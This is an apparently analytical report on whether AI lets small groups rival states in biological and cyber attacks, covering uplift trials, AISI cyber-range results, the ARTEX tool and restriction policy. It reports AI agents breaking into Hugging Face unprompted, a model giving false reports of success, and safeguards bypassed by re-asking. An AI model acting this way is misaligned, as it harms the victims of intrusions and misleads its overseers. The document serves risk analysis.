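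The sect's persistence is more worrying. Repeated accidents and failures did not stop it, and Tomomasa Nakagawa, the doctor in the inner circle, told Danzig and colleagues that it would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years. The biological failures led Asahara to conclude that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

### The anthrax letters

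The anthrax letters sent to American journalists and senators in September and October 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI held Bruce Ivins, an army anthrax researcher, solely responsible, but he killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

If the FBI was right that Ivins acted alone, one person can make an effective biological weapon. But Ivins had decades of experience and access to a secure government laboratory. The attack cost him very little because the government had already paid for his training and equipment, and few other people could have done it as cheaply.

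The low death toll is weak evidence of what such a person could do if he wanted to kill as many people as possible. One version of the letter advised the reader to take penicillin. Anthrax also doesn't normally spread from person to person, so the harm depended on how much the sender posted and who was exposed to it. A contagious disease could spread beyond the people first exposed.

Guns are a simpler way to kill dozens of people. The CTC Sentinel article compares the letters with the 2016 attack on an Orlando nightclub, in which a man with no training from any terrorist group shot 49 people dead, about ten times as many as the letters killed. Biology offers a clear advantage only to someone who wants to kill more people than guns can, and few people seem to want that.

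Such a short list of cases can't establish much. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001), written shortly before the anthrax letters, could name only one group that had ever tried to use biological agents to kill on a large scale. But *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that senior public figures and political scientists once expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. More than two decades later, no such attack had happened. This is a good reason to distrust confident timetables, but it is weaker evidence about the risk in a period when the technology is changing quickly.

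### Tacit knowledge and organisation

Aum's trouble with bacteria reflects a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and written instructions don't fully convey. For example, a protocol may say that cells should look healthy, but a beginner has to see many healthy and unhealthy cells before that instruction is much use.

Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that even expertise is not enough to develop a biological weapon. She compared the American and Soviet programmes with smaller ones, including South Africa's and Aum's, and found that success depended heavily on management, the organisation of work and the social environment. Scientists solve problems partly by watching each other and discussing what went wrong. Secret programmes restrict this contact to avoid detection, which hinders their research.

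Even the Soviet Union had this difficulty. Rigid planning and secrecy made its scientists concentrate on following the "correct" procedure, and some faked their results, according to Ouagrham-Gormley's account as summarised in reviews published by ISSF, a forum on international security studies. The publisher's summary of the book version, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015), calls developing bioweapons "difficult, protracted, and expensive", and says it rarely produces the expected results however much a programme spends.

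This is strong evidence that buying equipment and hiring graduates doesn't produce a weapon. It applies less well to a single person who has already worked for years in a good laboratory. They have no team to manage, and they learned the tacit knowledge openly from colleagues who didn't know how it might be used. If the FBI was right about who sent the anthrax letters, the sender fits that description.

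The American and Soviet programmes aimed to build large stocks of weapons that would survive storage and work reliably on a battlefield. A small group that released a contagious disease would need neither large stocks nor precise effects, so it could avoid some of the steps that governments found hardest. It would still need to obtain an agent that spreads, which none of the groups in these non-state cases came close to doing.

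### What AI adds to knowledge

AI might lower the barrier to entry by supplying some of the expertise that beginners lack. Tests of knowledge suggest it can supply a lot. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. The best model answered about 44% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities. The model did better than 94% of the experts.

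A model's good score doesn't show that an ordinary person can make use of it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could, using 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with AI models and with the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each worked under only one of the two conditions. Participants answered questions or solved computer-based problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest.

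Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though this comparison somewhat favours the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that many novices didn't know how to use them well or overruled good answers.

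All of this was desk work, on tasks whose answers could be marked. Nobody had to keep cells alive or work out why an experiment had failed. Such a study can show that AI narrows the gap in knowledge between a novice and an expert, but not that it narrows the gap in what they can do in a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial

The largest public test of that question ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, had no teacher and could not ask anyone online for help.

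They attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

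| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Core completion rate assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core completion rate predicted by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |

Unexpectedly few participants in either group finished, which makes the groups hard to compare. The results are compatible with AI users being anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times as likely to finish as the others. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it, so the lack of a clear difference is not good evidence that AI had no effect.

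Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, which they had planned in advance. Other results also suggested a modest benefit. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and the group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

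Even an uplift of 1.4 could compound in a long chain of steps like the one Sandberg and Nelson modelled. If an attacker has a 50% chance at each of ten steps, the chance of completing them all is about 0.1%. Raising each chance to 70% makes the overall chance 2.8%, or 29 times as high. The trial gives little support for a gain of that size. For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate was only 1.3, and its upper limit was 2.35. Gains also stop compounding if AI barely helps at one step.

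The modest effect had some ordinary causes. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching somebody do it. The AI models gave useful step-by-step advice on growing cells, but they often made mistakes about the DNA task, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

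More than half of the beginners in the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, and five completed all the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult for the same reasons that Ouagrham-Gormley gives. Some of the necessary tacit knowledge is evidently easier to pick up from videos and practice than experts assume.

But the participants were in a much better position than a real small group would be. The researchers gave them an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, simplified some tasks and kept the steps separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. An attacker would have to complete every step in secret, with an agent that could cause a pandemic.

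### Trained people and newer models

The study that tested knowledge may overstate how much AI helps in practice. The trial may understate what a trained person can do with newer models, because its participants were beginners using 2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because models are improving and people are learning to use them better.

Trained people may gain more than complete beginners from the same AI model because they know what to ask and can spot bad advice. If so, AI would most help people who were already fairly capable, such as the tens of thousands in Esvelt's estimate. It would not equalise attackers in the way the Colt principle suggests, but it could still increase the risk of a catastrophe.

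AI companies have set their own thresholds for this danger. Most of them distinguish between helping someone with limited training make a known weapon and helping an expert develop a new one. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025, partly because of trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier trials of this kind had only about 8 to 10 participants. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both decisions were precautions, so they don't show that either model could have enabled an attack.

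A more recent assessment fits the idea that AI helps capable people most. In its June 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The assessment is not independent, since Anthropic made the model, but the company has little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger to regulators.

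Safeguards reduce the help an ordinary user can get, but not reliably. Of the participants in Zhang's study who answered a question about getting sensitive information from the models, almost 90% reported little difficulty. According to the CTC Sentinel article, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 AI models, and about a third gave what the testers considered real assistance with planning or making a weapon for a mass-casualty attack. The mistakes about DNA in Hong's trial suggest that assistance may look useful to a tester but still fail in a laboratory.

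Bergen describes a quarter-century of exaggerated fears in that article, but he concludes that terrorists will probably be able to create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not. One of his reasons is that scientists at Stanford have used AI to design 16 new viruses. These viruses attack bacteria, not people, and he acknowledges that the work is highly complex and needs special laboratories. Another reason is that the warnings now come from the heads of AI companies instead of politicians. This is a weak reason, because those executives know their models well but have no special knowledge of terrorists or laboratory practice.

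His evidence about terrorists is more modest. A researcher who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of this involved biological weapons. Armed groups have so far used AI to get better at what they already do, and they usually prefer methods known to work.

A trial with 2026 models, more participants, and trained biologists as well as beginners would provide the most informative missing evidence. It would have to use harmless organisms, and the organisers might reasonably keep some results secret. Until someone runs such a trial, claims that AI has removed the practical barrier and claims that it can't do so both go beyond the evidence.

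### Gene-synthesis screening

AI advice doesn't provide materials, so controls on materials can work even if the advice becomes excellent. One such control is screening by companies that make DNA to order, which check who the customer is and compare the order with known hazards before making it. Most biologists use these companies for ordinary research. The participants in Hong's trial didn't face this barrier, because the researchers supplied their DNA.

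Esvelt estimates that secure and universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. This is a prediction, and he is not neutral because he co-founded a foundation that develops screening technology. If he is right, screening would cut the number of capable people from his estimate of 30,000 to fewer than 300. A hundredfold reduction cancels out 6.6 doublings, so if the number doubled every two years, screening would delay the danger by about 13 years.

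It matters a great deal that screening is universal. In 2022 the members of an industry group screened their orders at considerable expense, but other companies did not have to. Companies that screen bear a cost their competitors can avoid, so a voluntary system will tend to leave gaps. Determined attackers will look for those gaps, so screening 90% of orders could provide much less than 90% of the benefit. Legal requirements would help, but only if they covered the main producers in every country and somebody checked that they worked.

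Even a universal screening system would miss some people. A trusted scientist with a legitimate reason to handle dangerous organisms would pass the customer checks, as someone in Ivins's position presumably would have. Screening is also better at recognising known hazards than new ones, so it is most useful against the people Esvelt worries about most, who could copy someone else's work but not do original research. It is least useful against a well-funded organisation that could design its own agent.

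## Does AI make small groups as dangerous as states in computer attacks?

AI has made small groups more dangerous in computer attacks, but not as dangerous as states. A group with little skill can now break into many poorly defended networks quickly. States can use the same tools, and they have spies, more money and little fear of arrest. But AI can provide a much larger share of what a beginner lacks for a computer attack than for a biological one, because a computer attack needs no laboratory or DNA supplier.

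### What states had that criminals lacked

States used to have the skilled staff, undisclosed software flaws, time and patience for hacking that most criminals lacked. An undisclosed flaw is one that the software's maker doesn't know about and so can't fix. Brokers have publicly offered $2 million or more for a way into a popular phone.

Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, combined all four. It used four undisclosed flaws and damaged about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its makers, probably the United States and Israel, reportedly tested it on centrifuges of the same type, which no criminal gang had.

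Most computer crime did not require a state's capabilities. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has said that most ransomware incidents, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, result from poor basic security rather than sophisticated techniques. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. A state's advantages therefore mattered mostly against well-defended targets.

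AI greatly reduces the skilled work and time that an attack requires from people, because an AI agent (a model that carries out a series of actions on its own) can work through the night on many targets at once. It also makes undisclosed flaws easier to find. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* says that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities.

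AI provides only part of the patience that long spying operations require. Agents don't get bored, but a spy also has to stay unnoticed in a network for months. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a free program that lets AI models run intrusions with little human help. ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, and its users rely on finishing before anybody can respond. AI also doesn't provide an informer inside the target, or a government that will refuse to extradite the attacker.

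### From a weakly defended network to a hardened one

The most informative public tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Attacking one of its simulated company networks, called The Last Ones, requires a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody is defending it.

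AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole chain, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73% of AISI's separate expert-level tasks. No model could solve any of these tasks before April 2025.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The table gives the main results.

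| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (weakly defended) | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy (hardened) | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy (hardened) | 12 of 12 |

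The trend had already been speeding up. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of both trends. The test set can no longer measure such models properly, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more.

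AISI therefore built Zero Energy, which has much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that building it took five months and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which notes that an unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

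Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. Earlier models had mostly relied on weaknesses the designers had planted, but the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which is close to what states pay their best hackers to do.

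Several conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and a configuration mistake let the models start further inside than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a modern company. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

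OpenAI had reached a similar judgement in September, when GPT-6 Astra became the first model it classified as Critical for computer security. Under its 2025 safety framework, a model qualifies for that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI made the classification itself, but AISI's later test supports it.

### What more money buys

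*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computation used on an attempt raised performance by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

On that pattern, an attacker with 1,000 times the budget gets three tenfold increases in computation. These improve an attack, but don't make it 1,000 times better. Once a model succeeds almost every time, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, extra spending on the same target adds very little. The weapon therefore saturates against a single network, and a poor attacker could do almost as well as a rich one.

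The rich attacker can spend the rest of the money on other networks. At $168 a run, $20,000 pays for 119 attempts and $20 million pays for about 119,000, so the ratio is again 1,000. (AISI's price leaves out other costs of real attacks, such as choosing targets and using what the attacker steals.) AI may therefore make two attackers nearly equal against one company but leave them very unequal against a whole economy, much as the revolver did for a gunman and an army.

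### Cheap copies a few months later

Most small groups cannot use the best models without safeguards, but they can download open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of these with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short security tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, and on longer simulated attacks it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the long ones. In 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

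The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again.

Both open models fell well short of Mythos Preview, so open models may take longer to catch up after an unusually large jump. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. Haigh expects open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026, during 2027. He puts the lag at four to six months, so the first would arrive between January and March.

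### States, lone criminals and small crews

States were among the first to use AI agents for serious attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions. Claude's output also included false reports of success, so the operators needed to check it. The evidence comes only from Anthropic, though few others could have seen it.

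Less skilled attackers have also succeeded. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, sometimes of more than $500,000. It also described a ransomware seller in Britain who seemed unable to write the software without AI.

In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking attacker or small group with modest skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls (devices that guard the edge of a network) in over 55 countries in about five weeks. AI let the attackers work at the scale of a much larger team, but they still lacked the skill of a good one and usually gave up on well-defended targets to look for easier ones.

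ARTEX then made such attacks easier to copy. Its developer published it in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security tests, and attackers were using it by August. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once, and that some intruders gained high-level access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers who wanted money used it to steal personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another attack, on customers of a backup service, made it possible to access more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts.

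The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but others had already copied it. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 installations visible on the internet, and the FBI thinks the true number is much higher. Most of the attackers it analysed ran ARTEX with cheap Chinese models.

Todd writes in *FBI ARTEX Alert* that states as well as criminals have turned ARTEX into a weapon. The security company CrowdStrike, cited in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, says the Chinese group Vapor Panda used it to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. The group already had skilled staff.

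*What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence that ARTEX had caused a series of outages that hit Microsoft's office software, American air traffic and several banks in mid-November. Two weeks after the outages, the British prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the country's benefits. The government has not said who was responsible, so we can't yet use the attack as evidence about either states or small groups.

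### An actor's size is no longer its headcount

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although no human attacker had told them to. The number of people involved would be a misleading measure of the attack's size, just as the K/K ratio is misleading when it includes only a bomber's crew.

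Computation is a better measure of how many agents an attacker can run, and it costs money. But criminals can steal computation too. Amazon's researchers, whom The Vanguard USA also cites, found an ARTEX operation that stole the digital keys to other people's AI accounts and used those accounts to run the AI that searched for more keys. A small group could therefore run many more agents than it could afford, at least until the account owners noticed the bills.

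### Did novices gain more than experts?

AI equalises attackers only if it helps novices more than it helps experts. Nobody seems to have published a good test of this for computer attacks. A good test would resemble Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, with novices and professionals each attempting the same attacks with and without AI. AISI tested models working alone, so it didn't measure how much they could help a human attacker.

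Official assessments suggest that AI helps all types of attacker. In early 2024 the NCSC judged that all of them, skilled and less skilled, were already using AI, and that its effect on the threat would be uneven. It later forecast that AI tools were highly likely to give more states and more non-state groups the ability to break into computers. By November 2026 it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. But IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

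The answer probably depends on the target. The figures in this table are invented, but they fit the cases so far.

| Target | Novice's chance of success, before and after AI | Expert's chance, before and after AI | Ratio, expert to novice, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly defended network | 1% → 60% | 50% → 80% | 1.3 |
| Well-defended network | 0% → 1% | 5% → 20% | 20 |

Without AI, the expert is 50 times as likely as the novice to succeed against a poorly defended network, and AI nearly closes that gap. Against a well-defended network, AI gives the novice a chance of success for the first time, but it adds only one percentage point, compared with 15 for the expert. Amazon's attackers, who gave up on hard targets, resemble the novices in this table.

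Zero Energy suggests that the lower row could change. If a model can break into a hardened network without help, its user's skill matters much less, and the main difference between attackers becomes access to an unrestricted model. A state might get access by building its own model, stealing one or pressuring a company. A small group would mostly have to wait for an open-weight model or find a way past the safeguards. AISI thinks a person steering the model could improve its results, which would preserve some of the expert's advantage.

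States still seem to dominate attacks on the most important targets. Britain's NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and linked about 75% of them to states, according to Fakti.bg's *Прогнозират AI атаки срещу критичната инфраструктура на Острова до 2028 г*, a Bulgarian report on the agency's annual review. Motive partly explains this, since criminals can make money more safely elsewhere. Most of those months also came before Mythos Preview, and all of them came before ARTEX.

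### Selected users and the defenders' head start

The companies with the strongest models have tried to let defenders use them first. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too powerful for general release and announced Project Glasswing alongside the model (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Selected companies and software maintainers in the project used the model to look for flaws in their own systems. OpenAI released a public version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced requests about computer attacks, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

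If the lag stays at four to seven months, defenders have about that long to find and fix the flaws a new model can exploit. Defenders also have an advantage in access, because a company can legally give an AI system its source code and full access to its network, while an attacker has to work from outside. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses for such access: strengthening systems, detecting and investigating attacks, and automating the response.

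Ordinary hardening also helps, though perhaps not for long. GPT-5.5 could complete the attack on the weakly defended network, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the hardened one. Astra, the next generation, got through every time. Hardening therefore kept out at least one generation of models that might have beaten weak security, although nobody in the test was watching for intruders.

Defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them, and a public fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Haigh advises organisations to deal with serious flaws within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't repair. He admits that this advice is not new. Many hospitals and small firms have failed to follow it for years. In its forecast to 2027, the NCSC said there would almost certainly be a divide between systems that keep pace with AI and a large number that are more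 vulnerable. *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) describes a 90-day campaign that the FBI began in December 2026 to help organisations that run these more vulnerable systems.

Restricted release also doesn't prevent all misuse. ARTEX can run on closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as open ones, and criminals can use stolen accounts. But a company can close an account when it notices misuse, as Anthropic did in its 2025 cases, while nobody can cut off a criminal who runs a model on their own computer.

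### Routes from a computer attack to a catastrophe

No computer attack has yet come close to causing a global catastrophe. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in 2017, is often called the most destructive so far, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Bostrom counts a halving of world output for more than a decade as devastation. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so halving it would take about 5,500 attacks as damaging as NotPetya every year.

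NotPetya illustrates the most plausible way for a small group to match a state. It copied itself from one computer to another, so the harm depended little on how many machines the attacker infected first. A graduate student had shown this in 1988, when his experimental program got out of control and disabled several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of those then on the internet. With AI, a small group might find the undisclosed flaws that would let such a program spread through modern systems.

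In the proposed catastrophe, a program like this shuts down electricity, payments, water and hospitals in many countries at once, and people die because the services can't recover in time. Each part of this has some support. Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed some 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. The NCSC thinks a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware is highly likely to hit critical British infrastructure by 2028.

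The damage from computer attacks is hard to sustain. Ukrainian engineers restored the power within about six hours, partly by operating switches by hand, and most of the computers that CrowdStrike crashed were working again within about a week. Computers can be restored from backups. To cause lasting devastation, an attacker would have to hit many countries that use different equipment, and either destroy equipment that takes months to replace or keep breaking systems faster than engineers could repair them. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's modelled a major attack on the world's payment systems and put the loss at $3.5 trillion over five years, or about 0.6% of world output over that period.

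A computer attack could also lead, more indirectly, to nuclear war. It could interfere with a country's warning or command systems, or a government could mistake a small group's attack for a rival's preparations for war. In 1979 somebody ran a training program by mistake, and American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked with radar stations and found nothing. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into some of its military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had advised them.

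In both cases people had time to find out what had happened. They would be much less certain to have time during a nuclear crisis if AI agents were attacking hundreds of systems in a few hours. A small group could cause a nuclear war without having a state's power, but only if a nuclear state made a terrible mistake.

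## Is it safer to restrict dangerous capabilities or to spread defences?

It is probably safest to restrict a few dangerous capabilities for as long as the restrictions work, and to spend that time building defences. Restrictions get harder to enforce as a technology gets cheaper, and the most thorough ones would need surveillance that is itself dangerous. But defences can take years to install, and there may be no good defence against some weapons.

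### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom asks how civilisation could survive a technology that let almost anyone destroy a city. He thinks most of the obvious measures would fail. Secrecy and controls on materials would break down, as they do in his "easy nukes" thought experiment, and punishment wouldn't deter people who are willing to die, even if the police were certain to catch them.

Changing people's minds wouldn't achieve much either. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to bring civilisation down. Suppose it could take anywhere from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing people then helps only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one, which has a probability of (log₁₀ 2)/4, or about 7.5%.

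That leaves preventive policing, or stopping people before they act. In the version Bostrom calls the "high-tech panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones covering every direction. AI systems analyse the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both people and software monitor the officers. At Bostrom's example price of $140 per person per year, watching 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, or roughly 1% of world output.

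If one country refused to take part in surveillance, someone there could still start a pandemic that killed billions of people elsewhere. Bostrom therefore pairs surveillance with global governance strong enough to make every state comply.

The system would also have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 8,000 people. If each of them made one attempt and the police stopped 99.9%, eight would succeed. Civilisation could survive that if each success destroyed one city. But if one success could kill billions, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000 and still have a 90% chance of stopping them all.

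Bostrom gives no overall verdict on the panopticon, though critics sometimes treat it as his recommendation. He says only that the vulnerable world hypothesis provides a reason for such measures, and that the reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is. He also warns that despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, that an intolerant majority could impose its views, and that people who knew everything was on record might become timid and conventional. He adds that a world government would be a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology took it over, people might never be able to try an alternative.

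Bostrom thinks it could be too late to start building the system once a dangerous invention appears, because the work would take years and the warning might last only days. Governments could instead build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to turn it on.

Bostrom replies that good design could reduce the danger. For example, anyone who wanted to use the system might need permission from several independent bodies, and officials might see only the information they needed. He adds that building a careful system in calm times could prevent a harsher one from being built in a panic. Neither point is very reassuring, because a government that wanted to abuse the system would probably start by taking over the independent bodies, and a panicking government could make a careful system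 harsher.

The case for a panopticon is weak at present because nobody has shown that a technology of this kind exists. Bostrom's more modest suggestions are easier to defend because they would be useful even if the hypothesis is false. They include background checks in some laboratories, licences for amateur biology and a small number of closely monitored DNA suppliers.

### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

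Governments could instead control the tools. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, proposed this for AI in 2025. Under their plan, governments would track advanced AI chips to keep them away from terrorists, developers would guard the parameters of dangerous models against theft, and safeguards would stop the models from helping with attacks. (They have a separate proposal for rival states, which would deter each other from seizing dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.)

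The usual precedent for restriction is the control of nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that this took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. Even partial enforcement was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck.

AI chips are physical too, but the number needed for a given task keeps falling. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, criticises the plan for this reason in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes rules about the most advanced models from rules about a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. Only a few organisations can build the most advanced models, so governments can keep track of them, but a fixed capability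 comes within more people's reach every year.

Toner imagines nuclear bombs needing less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of the metal. In the earlier cost example, the price of a capability fell from $100 million to $15,000 in eight years, so inspectors who began by watching a few companies would end up watching home computers. Toner concludes that a serious attempt at permanent control would be ineffective and would damage freedom. This would be true even if the government in charge were honest and competent.

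The practical dispute is mostly about open-weight models. A user can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards and run it where the developer can't monitor it. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that this makes misuse impossible to detect, so an approach modelled on nuclear safeguards is no longer sufficient.

A ban on releasing dangerous models would have to cover almost everybody able to train one, because a single release is enough to spread the capability. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues warn in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses. Chinese companies made both open-weight models that AISI tested in July 2026. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight releases, partly in the hope that American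 models would become a global standard.

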